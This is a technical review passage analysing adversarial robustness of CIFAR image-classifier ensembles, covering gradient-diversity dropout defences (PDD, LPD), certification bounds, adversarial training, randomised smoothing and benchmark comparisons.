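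The reported improvements are much larger. Zhao and colleagues measured 36.2% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 ensemble under PGD at ε = 0.01. Wu and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy for PDD with DEG at ε = 0.02, and higher accuracy for LPD. These figures come from two different teams, but they suggest that both defences roughly double the perturbation PGD needs.

When the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the gain can be smaller still. The formula then uses the sum of the absolute values of the average gradient's entries instead of the gradient's length. If these entries vary independently from member to member, the gain is again about √K. But members that use different parts of an image may give no gain at all. If one member uses only the left third of the image, another the middle and the last the right, their gradients are orthogonal, but the attacker can still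 change every pixel by ε and so attack all three members at full strength.

### Explaining a fourfold gain

Huang and colleagues report that PDD with DEG improved resistance to L2 attacks about fourfold over the baseline. For three linear members to achieve this through gradient direction alone, the average cosine between their gradients would have to fall from 0.20 to about −0.46. This corresponds to an angle of 117°, close to the maximum of 120° for three equally separated gradients. The published cosines for PDD are close to zero, so even at face value they do not support gradient direction as the sole explanation.

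Gradients that oppose one another everywhere would also make the ensemble useless. If the gradients of three linear members cancel, the averaged logits are the same for every image. *TRS* penalises the absolute value of the cosine between gradients, so the ideal angle is 90° and opposed gradients are not rewarded. DEG penalises the cosine itself, which favours opposed gradients.

An ensemble gains even less from differing gradients when its members are very confident. Averaging their probabilities is then close to taking a majority vote, so with three members the attacker only has to fool two. If the cosine between each pair of gradients is c, this takes a perturbation of length (m/G)·√(2/(1 + c)). The table gives the required length as a multiple of m/G for three members and one wrong class.

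| Cosine of each pair | Averaged logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.46 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| −0.46 | about 6 | 1.92 |
| −0.5 | no limit | 2.00 |

In an ensemble that decides by majority vote, members with gradients as opposed as possible would increase the length of the perturbation needed to fool the ensemble by only 55% compared with ordinary members, so a fourfold gain must have another source.

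Each member could have become more robust, with a larger ratio m/G. If the gradients were also orthogonal, this ratio would have to be about 3.4 times the baseline's. The members' responses could also curve, so that their leads fall more slowly further from the image than they do at the image itself. Or the attack may have missed adversarial perturbations that exist.

The last explanation has the most support. Ke and colleagues' dropout greatly raised accuracy under PGD even in a single network, and Auto-PGD later removed most of PDD's apparent robustness on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.02. To separate the explanations, one could attack a single PDD member and an ordinary network through their logit margins and compare the perturbations needed. If the PDD member needed a perturbation three times as long, most of the gain would come from stronger members. If the lengths were about the same, the original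 attack on the ensemble probably failed.

### Why different gradients need smooth members

A network's gradient at an input describes the network only near that input. Suppose two ensemble members have orthogonal gradients of length G at an input, and each gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance. The gradients can become parallel if each turns by 45°, which requires each to change by at least 0.71G and so takes a distance of at least 0.71G/β.

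A typical LPD gradient has a length of about 10⁻⁸ at the image, and the attack results imply that β is at least 1.1, so two such gradients could line up within a distance of about 10⁻⁸. A perturbation at ε = 0.02 can be 1.11 long, so the gradients' directions at the image barely restrict the attack.

*TRS* turns the combined effect of direction and smoothness into bounds on transfer. In these bounds, a perturbation transfers only if it makes both models choose a particular wrong label, the target. The upper bound is

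$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-rB\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar c}{2}}\right)-\beta r^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The terms are as follows:

- ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on unaltered images.
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the target label on any unaltered image.
- r is the largest permitted Euclidean length of the perturbation.
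- B is an upper limit on the length of the loss gradients.
- c̄ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients for any input and label.
- β limits how fast the gradients change.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. If a direction is within less than half the angle between them of one gradient, it must be more than half that angle from the other, so no perturbation can align perfectly with both.

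As an example, let both average losses be 0.1, ℓ_min be 5 and rB be 1. The bound then depends on smoothness much more than on direction:

| βr² | Identical gradients | Orthogonal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 25% |
| 3.5 | no bound | no bound |

The bound is hard to apply to real networks. As defined, ℓ_min includes images that belong to the target class. A good model's loss on those images is almost zero, so the bound is useful only if one leaves them out. The cosine c̄ is the largest over all inputs, but the published cosines are for 2,000 test images. In ReLU networks, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β exists.

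*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha)-(\eta_1+\eta_2)-\frac{r(1+\alpha)+u_1(1-\alpha)}{u_2+r}-\frac{r(1-\alpha)}{u_2+r}\sqrt{2-2\underline{c}}$$

Here α is the largest share of attacks that fail on the first model, η₁ and η₂ are the models' error rates, and c̲ is the smallest cosine between their gradients. u₁ and u₂ compare the change in loss that the attack needs with the length of the gradient, with an allowance for curvature.

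u₂ is normally negative, because the target label's loss has to fall for the attack to succeed. The factor in front of the square root is then at least 1 − α, and the term before it cannot be negative. The bound can therefore be positive only if √(2 − 2c̲) is below 1, which requires a cosine above 0.5 for every input. Ordinary members have a median cosine of about 0.20, so the theorem does not guarantee any transfer between them, although attacks do transfer between them in practice.

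The experiments in *TRS* are more informative for this question than its bounds. They include three training penalties. The first uses only the cosine, the second also shortens each gradient at the training image, and the full TRS method searches near the image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 50 steps for PGD.

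| Attack | Cosine only | Short gradients at the image | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 44.2 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 50.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 15.1 |

The cosine penalty alone gave the best result against a single large step but no protection against PGD, even at half the perturbation bound. One would expect this if the members' gradients differ at the image but become useful to the attacker at nearby points. Short gradients at the image, which Wu and colleagues present as evidence of LPD's smoothness, also gave little protection by themselves. All three versions include the cosine penalty, so the comparison does not show how much of TRS's robustness would remain with smoothness alone.

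### Conditions for a guaranteed radius

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions for such a guarantee when an ensemble averages its members' probabilities. Let m̄ be the average lead in probability of the correct class over a wrong one, and let ḡ be the average gradient of that lead. If the gradient of each class's probability changes by at most β per unit of distance, the ensemble is safe within radius r if, for every wrong class,

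$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\bar m}{r}-\beta r$$

and it cannot be safe if, for any wrong class,

$$\|\bar g\| > \frac{\bar m}{r}+\beta r$$

With β = 0, the two conditions meet at r = m̄/‖ḡ‖, the linear formula from the start of this section. With β above 0, the theorem gives no answer in the gap between them. Yang, Li and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large margins as sufficient and necessary for certified robustness, but the exact condition concerns the length of the average gradient. Shortening each member's gradient reduces that length just as well as making the gradients point in different directions.

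The first condition also shows how curvature reduces the benefit of diversity. For three members with an average lead of 0.9 and gradients of length 1, it guarantees the following radii:

| β | Identical gradients | Orthogonal gradients | Gradients that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.56 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Orthogonality raises the guaranteed radius by 73% when β is 0, by 23% when β is 1 and by 7% when β is 10. At β = 10, even an average gradient of zero guarantees a radius of only 0.30. The tiny gradients of PDD and LPD members therefore guarantee little protection unless someone also shows that β is small.

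Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks are usually not smooth enough for a useful guarantee. When they used randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the image, an ordinary ensemble of three raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 from 21.9% to only 24.2%.

### What a combination of classifiers can achieve

Another theorem, from *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022), gives an exact condition that does not involve gradients. In it, an opponent chooses a mixture of training images, permitted perturbations and wrong labels. Some weighted combination of the available classifiers resists every permitted perturbation of every training image if and only if, for every such mixture, at least one classifier gives the correct label more often than the opponent's wrong label, by some fixed minimum amount.

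Three members fail this test if one perturbation makes members 1 and 2 choose the same wrong label, another does this to members 1 and 3, and a third does it to members 2 and 3, possibly on different images. If the opponent uses the three equally often, each member is right a third of the time and gives the wrong label two thirds of the time. No voting weights can help, because each member would need more than half of the total weight to outvote the other two. The members can pass only if at least one pair never fails in this way. The theorem covers only training images, so members that pass may still fail on new ones.

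In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) proved that an ensemble of two networks has a lower expected error than a single network on pairs of images that are very close together but belong to different classes. Adversarial defences tend to flatten the loss surface, which makes such pairs hard to tell apart. The result holds whether the ensemble averages the two networks' scores or takes the larger score for each class.

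The proof assumes that the networks are fully connected, that their curvature is limited, and that a matrix computed from their weights and activation derivatives stays within certain limits. It also assumes that they are what Deng and Mu call acceptable classifiers. For each image in a pair, an acceptable classifier has at least a 42.5% probability of classifying that image correctly with high confidence and wrongly assigning the other to the same class with lower confidence. It therefore gets exactly one of the two images right at least 85% of the time, so its accuracy on the pairs is between 42.5% and 57.5%. This excludes classifiers that usually get both images right.

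In the simplest case, each network always gets one image of the pair right, chosen as if by an independent coin toss. Half the time, two networks get different images right. The correct network is then more confident on each image, so their average gets both right. Otherwise, both networks get the same image right, and the average gets only that one right. Accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 75%. This benefit of diversity is real, but it applies to pairs of images from a dataset, not to perturbations that an attacker has computed against the ensemble. The theorem does not give the size of the gain in general, and it does not cover ResNets or larger ensembles.

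### When failures stop being independent

The most optimistic argument for diversity comes from voting. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* considers an odd number k of models, each of which a perturbation fools with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the failures are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

$$e^{-k\,D(1/2\,\|\,p)} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

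where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The bound falls exponentially as k grows, but it is loose for small ensembles. If p is 0.2, three independent models lose the vote 10.4% of the time, while the bound is 51%. It takes nine models for the bound to fall below the 20% failure rate of a single model.

The second theorem allows failures to be correlated. If the correlation between any two models is at most ρ, the share of models that a perturbation fools has a variance of at most v, and the bound becomes

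$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{v}{v+\left(\frac12-p\right)^2}, \qquad v = \frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}\,p(1-p)$$

This bound no longer falls to zero as the ensemble grows. If p is 0.2, it levels off at 15% when ρ is 0.1 and at 47% when ρ is 0.5. For three models with the same p and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 54%, so it gives no reason to prefer the ensemble to one model.

The theorems allow any rule for choosing the perturbation, but p and ρ depend on the rule. If the attacker computes the perturbation on an unrelated network, each member may well have a low and nearly independent chance of failing. But an attacker who targets member 1 of a three-member ensemble makes that member fail almost every time, which violates the condition that p is below one half. The vote is then wrong whenever either of the other two fails. If each of those fails independently 20% of the time, the vote is wrong in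 about 36% of cases, compared with 10.4% if all three members failed independently at that rate.

The attacker can also try many perturbations of the same image and keep the best. If each has a 10.4% chance of fooling the majority, independently of the others, then at least one of twenty succeeds 89% of the time. An optimiser does better because it searches for perturbations that make the members fail together.

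The difference between the two kinds of attack can be calculated exactly for linear models. The Rashomon-set paper proves that a perturbation aimed at one linear model reduces another's margin in proportion to the cosine between their weight vectors. The other kind of attack targets the sum of three models' margins. The table compares how fast each attack reduces a member's margin, as a percentage of the fastest possible rate for that member.

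| Cosine of each pair | Another member, when the attack targets one | Every member, when the attack targets all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 68% |
| 0 | 0% | 58% |

Making the gradients orthogonal stops transfer completely but slows the joint attack by only about a sixth. An ensemble can therefore have a low transfer rate and still be weak, as the results for three-member DVERGE ensembles showed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also distinguish the share of models fooled by an attack on one model from the share fooled by an attack computed on several.

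An ensemble usually has many directions that harm every member. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes measuring the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence at once, with zero as the ideal. With three members, the share is 50% when their gradients are identical, about 17% when each pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.20, and 12.5% when the gradients are orthogonal. An attacker needs only one good direction, so a fall from 17% to 12.5% gives little protection.

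The Rashomon-set paper reports an experiment that attacked up to ten decision trees at once, using samples of 100 data points. The trees became more accurate under attack as their number grew, which seems to favour the defender. But each attack had to fool every tree, while an attack on a majority vote has to fool only just over half. Decision trees also have no gradients to follow, and the search for adversarial examples took exponential time. An attacker facing neural networks can add up the members' losses and follow the gradient of the sum.

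Attacks transferred more readily in the same paper's test of ten image classifiers that share a frozen backbone, the part of the network that computes most of the features. A PGD attack on one classifier at ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0% and the average accuracy of the other nine to 61.7%, so about two thirds of the loss in accuracy transferred. The paper describes this as poor transfer, but a vote among these classifiers would be far from the independent case.

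### The CROWN test of LPD

Certification can test an ensemble without relying on an attack. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that earlier work on diverse ensembles had tested them only with existing attacks and had certified nothing. A certificate for an ensemble should cover its members jointly. If each of three members has an adversarial example within the bound, but no single perturbation within it fools two of them at once, checking the members separately would certify none of them, although a majority vote would be safe.

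Wu and colleagues tested LPD with CROWN, a method that encloses each nonlinear step of a network between two straight lines. CROWN carries these limits through the layers to calculate a minimum lead of the correct class over every other class for all perturbations within the bound. If every minimum lead is positive, the image has no adversarial example within the bound. If any is negative, one may exist, or the limits may just be too loose.

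CROWN needs so much memory that a standard ResNet-18 did not fit on a 32-gigabyte graphics card, so Wu and colleagues reduced the number of initial channels in each of the three members from 64 to 4. They set ε to 0.0005 and used the first 200 CIFAR-10 test images that all the compared models classified correctly. They report that LPD and PDD had far more certified images than the baseline and ADP, with LPD slightly ahead of PDD, but they show the results only in a plot, without counts.

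This is the best evidence that the advantage of PDD and LPD is not due entirely to masked gradients, because CROWN does not search for adversarial examples by following the loss. Multiplying the logits by a constant also does not change which images CROWN certifies, but it does change the size of the calculated leads, so only their signs are comparable between methods. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019), whose procedure Wu and colleagues followed, warns that such margins can be compared between models only if they are on a similar scale.

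The tested bound is one fortieth of the ε = 0.02 used in the attack tests, so a certificate at this bound does not cover attacks of that size. The bound allows each colour value to change by about an eighth of a step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would round every value back to the original.

The networks are also much smaller than those in the main experiments. If the later layers shrank in proportion to the first, the last hidden layer had 32 units instead of 512. Each narrow activation interval in LPD would then usually hold only one or two units, so the counts that set the keep rates would be very rough.

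Even the difference from the baseline may have arisen either because the ordinary ensemble had adversarial examples at ε = 0.0005 or because CROWN's limits were looser for it than for the dropout ensembles. Running a strong attack at the same ε on the images without certificates would help to distinguish these explanations. If it found few adversarial examples, the dropout methods would mainly have made the networks easier to certify. Testing whether diversity contributed would also require certifying each member separately and comparing the results with those for the ensemble.

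## Adding adversarial training or certified smoothing

A builder can also combine dropout in the last hidden layer with a defence that has held up better under attack, such as adversarial training or randomised smoothing, the second of which comes with a proof. Wu and colleagues tested PDD and LPD with adversarial training but not with smoothing.

### Dropout with adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the weights that do best on the worst permitted perturbations:

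$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, each training step uses an attack such as PGD to search for the worst δ for a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 ensembles this way, using either FGSM or PGD as the training attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

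| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.04 | FGSM, ε = 0.08 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.1 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| FGSM + PDD | 59.6 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 19.5 |
| FGSM + LPD | 61.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 21.3 |
| PGD | 44.1 | 21.7 | 44.1 | 15.7 |
| PGD + PDD | 55.6 | 34.7 | 51.0 | 26.1 |
| PGD + LPD | 56.7 | 36.4 | 53.1 | 27.5 |

Adversarial training provides most of the accuracy gain at ε = 0.02. An ordinary ensemble has 2.9% accuracy there, compared with 29.9% for PDD with DEG and 44.1% for training on PGD examples alone. Adding dropout to PGD training raises accuracy by another 7 to 9 points at ε = 0.02, and by 10 to 12 points at ε = 0.04, where the starting accuracy is much lower. Dropout also helps more when the training attack is weaker. For example, LPD doubles the FGSM-trained ensemble's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02.

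These gains could be real, or PGD may have missed adversarial examples, as it did for PDD without adversarial training. The table gives no accuracy on unaltered images and no results for AutoAttack or transfer attacks, and Wu and colleagues do not give the perturbation bound used in training. They also did not test ordinary dropout with adversarial training. That control would show whether the members' different activation ranges matter or whether any dropout in that layer would work as well.

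### When the training attack is too weak

Many papers report that combining their defence with adversarial training works better than using either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that several such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself, and they blamed the attack used in training.

Suppose the worst perturbation of an image would cut the probability of the correct class to 5%, but the training attack only cuts it to 99%. For the correct class, the factor p − y in the gradient then has magnitude 0.01 instead of 0.95, so the weight update is roughly 95 times weaker and the network learns almost nothing from that image. Training can also lower the loss on the attack's images without making the network more robust, by making its gradients less useful to the attack. A defence that masks gradients makes this easier.

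The FGSM rows above show a mild version of the problem. At ε = 0.04, the ensemble trained on FGSM examples without dropout keeps 41.1% accuracy against FGSM but 3.6% against PGD.

A more extreme case is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that sets all but the k largest activations in a layer to zero. Small changes to the image switch units on and off, so the output jumps and the attacker gets misleading gradients. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by estimating a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random perturbations of the input and running PGD for 100 steps. The defence had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training would have given the network.

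PDD and LPD also switch units off according to their activations. If the masks are off at test time, the finished ensemble does not have these jumps, but they may still have affected the attack used in training. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the masks were on while PGD computed the training examples. If PGD drew a new mask at every step, some steps went in the wrong direction, and very confident members would have weakened the attack further.

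A builder can avoid both problems by computing the adversarial training examples with the dropout masks off and using the logit margin as the attack's loss. Running a 100-step attack on a few hundred training images every few epochs also helps. If that attack reaches much higher losses than the training attack, the training attack is too weak.

### More members, less robustness

Adding members to an adversarially trained ensemble does not always help. Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, with these accuracies in percent:

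| Members | No attack | PGD | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.8 | 44.9 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 42.4 | 40.8 |
| 8 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

Without adversarial training, DVERGE became much more robust as it grew from three members to eight. With it, the same growth raised accuracy by about three points on unaltered images and lowered it by about three under attack. One possible reason is that with eight members, each trains on the weaknesses of seven others instead of two, and these may crowd out the adversarial examples aimed at the member itself. Yu and colleagues did not test this. They also did not include adversarially trained ensembles without DVERGE, so the table can't show whether DVERGE helped or hurt at any size.

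These results are at least easier to trust than most, because MORA, the attack that reweights members, lowered accuracy by only one or two points more than PGD did. On the three-member DVERGE ensemble without adversarial training, MORA lowered accuracy by 19 points more than PGD, with a perturbation bound a third as large.

### Collaborative ensemble adversarial training

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, give the members a reason to help one another. Their method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), attacks the whole ensemble to make the training examples and then updates each member separately. When it trains member a, it gives more weight to images on which members b and c disagree, because a's answer will often decide the outcome there. The weight is

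$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}$$

where h is a member's probability for the correct class on the altered image. With μ = 5, an image to which b gives 0.9 and c gives 0.3 gets a weight of 20, while an image on which they agree gets 1. The weight multiplies a penalty on the squared difference between a's predictions for the altered and the original image. A similar term, with its own constant, pulls a's predictions for unaltered images towards the correct label.

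With three ResNet-20s, CEAT had 51.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031. The best of six earlier ensemble methods, all with adversarial training, had 47.7% and 22.3%. Adding a fourth network raised CEAT's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 53.2%.

In the ablation, three members trained with plain ensemble adversarial training and no extra loss kept 56.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. That beats all six earlier methods, which ranged from 42.6% for GAL to 51.4%, with ADP at 46.0%. The diversity terms may not fully explain the gap, because Li and colleagues trained ADP, GAL and TRS with one optimiser shared by all members, but gave each member of the plain ensemble its own. Even so, a new method has to beat well-run plain ensemble adversarial training.

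CEAT was 2.9 points more accurate than the plain ensemble under PGD. CEAT's accuracy was 7.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Li and colleagues do not report the plain ensemble's accuracy under AutoAttack, so some or all of CEAT's advantage could disappear under that attack.

CEAT's CIFAR-100 results also raise a doubt about the baseline for PDD and LPD. Linear interpolation between the two PGD results of Wu and colleagues gives their PGD-trained ensemble without dropout an accuracy of about 28% at ε = 0.031. CEAT kept 32.2% accuracy under PGD at that bound, with members that have about a fortieth as many weights as a ResNet-18. The attacks differ and the interpolation is rough, but better adversarial training might have closed some of the gap that dropout appeared to close.

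### Changing the training images instead

In *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give each ensemble member different training images, so the members can train separately. They use the Fourier transform to split each image into frequencies and keep the strong ones, which carry most of what a person would recognise. They replace the weakest with random noise and those in between with frequencies from an adversarial version of the image, and the image keeps its correct label.

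Each adversarial version targets a particular wrong class. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of a correct and a wrong class, and with three members, the method trains two of them against each pair. This leaves each member with 30 pairs as weaknesses, none of which it shares with another member. The method spreads weaknesses more directly than PDD's activation ranges, which have no fixed connection to any class.

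An ensemble of three ResNet-20s kept 19.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 0.02, compared with 0% for ADP on both. The CIFAR-10 figure is too high as a measure of robust accuracy, because BIM, a much simpler attack, reduced the same ensemble to 16.6%. AutoAttack also left a DVERGE ensemble with 43.3% at ε = 0.01 in these tests, while Yu and colleagues measured 30.6%. Zhang and colleagues define their ensemble as a vote among the members' chosen labels, which has no useful gradient, and this may have weakened the attack.

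Zhang and colleagues also trained an ensemble of eight much larger networks, WideResNet-28-10s, which kept 34.6% accuracy at ε = 8/255. Three adversarially trained models in the same comparison kept between 49.1% and 55.7%, but their accuracy on unaltered images was only 85–86%, compared with 93.7% for the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their method where accuracy on unaltered images must stay above 90%.

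### Randomised smoothing and CEAR

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. If the top class wins at least a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

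$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ. A larger radius needs more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify.

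*CEAR* applies this to ensembles of five networks. Each member trains on soft labels from a teacher network, with a different amount of noise, and members with higher certified accuracy get more weight in the vote. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R, for σ = 1.

| R | One smoothed network | Earlier smoothed ensemble | CEAR |
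|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 26 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 1.25 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| 1.75 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The longest perturbation allowed has a length of 1.11 at ε = 0.02 and 1.74 at 8/255. CEAR therefore certifies at least 18% of the images at ε = 0.02 and at least 10% at 8/255. These percentages are lower limits on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper limit. However, CEAR misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images at this noise level.

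CEAR's lead also depends on weak baselines. At a radius of 1.5, it certifies 15% of the images, compared with 6% for its single-network smoothed baseline, but Yang, Li and colleagues reached 21.9% with a single smoothed network.

CEAR also adds noise to the input at test time, with the stated aim of obscuring gradients. In a test at ε = 0.03, attacks on CEAR succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 97% for one smoothed network. But each attack on CEAR targeted only one member of the ensemble, while the attacks on the single network targeted it directly. A proper test would attack all five members together and average the gradient over the noise. The certificates do not depend on the choice of attack, because they hold for every perturbation within the certified radius.

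That also makes smoothing a good test for PDD and LPD. One could train PDD members on noisy images, smooth the ensemble and compare its certified accuracy with that of an ordinary ensemble trained on the same noise. Tiny gradients could not inflate the result, because certification uses only the labels the ensemble predicts for noisy copies of each image.

### The public leaderboard

The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 93.7% on unaltered images. It is a single WideResNet-94-16 with about 366 million weights, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The second-ranked entry had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but an attack adapted to its unusual activation step reduced that to 73.1%.

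Results on CIFAR-100 are much lower. Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-100 (L-inf, epsilon=8/255, test)*, a collection of published results, includes a WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 that kept 39.2% accuracy under attack. Larger networks may well have scored higher.

These numbers are not comparable with the 53.1% for LPD with adversarial training. A bound of 8/255 is 57% larger than 0.02, and accuracy falls quickly in this range. Doubling the bound from 0.02 to 0.04 cut the PGD-trained CIFAR-100 ensemble's accuracy from 44.1% to 15.7%. The leaderboard also uses AutoAttack instead of PGD, and its top networks are far larger and were trained on far more images.

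Every perturbation allowed at 0.02 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network is at least as robust at 0.02 as at 8/255. The leading CIFAR-10 network is therefore well ahead of LPD without adversarial training, which kept 45.9% accuracy at 0.02 under a weaker attack. The leading network's results also weaken the case for the Fourier method at high accuracy on unaltered images, because the eight WideResNets, with about 290 million weights in total, match its accuracy on those images but have less than half its robust accuracy. The leading network's extra training images may explain much of that difference.

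According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *RobustBench* documentation, a defence must generally have non-zero input gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation at test time to be eligible for entry. The documentation's reason is that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with provable guarantees. With its masks off, LPD would give the same output every time, but gradients of about 10⁻⁸ would meet the gradient rule only technically.

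### A fair comparison

A builder who wants to know whether the dropout is worth adding should train four systems with the same adversarial training:

- one wide ResNet-18
- three ordinary ResNet-18s
- three ResNet-18s with PDD
- three ResNet-18s with LPD

The wide network should have about 33 million weights, as many as the other systems. Making every layer √3 times as wide, with 111 initial channels instead of 64, roughly triples both the weights and the computation per image, so the network matches a three-member ensemble in both. Without this network, the comparison cannot show whether a single model with the same number of weights would perform better.

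The systems should also get equal training time. With ten PGD steps per batch, each epoch needs about eleven times as many passes as ordinary training and takes about 10 minutes for three members on the graphics card that Wu and colleagues used. PDD would add about 40 seconds per epoch if the masks are off during the attack, so over 200 epochs the ordinary ensemble should get about 13 extra epochs. DEG would more than double the time, so any system without it should get twice as many epochs. If the search for LPD's unpublished constant γ takes ten training runs, each of the other systems should also get ten runs to tune its learning rate and training bound.

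The builder should test all four systems against AutoAttack and MORA at both 0.02 and 8/255, with at least three training runs per system. The comparison should be at equal accuracy on unaltered images, because a defence can easily trade that accuracy for accuracy under attack, or the reverse. For example, changing two constants in CEAT raised its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 85.7% to 89.1% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.8% to 46.7%.

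If the wide network does best, there is no reason to build an ensemble for robustness. If the three ordinary members do as well as those with PDD or LPD, the builder can omit the dropout.
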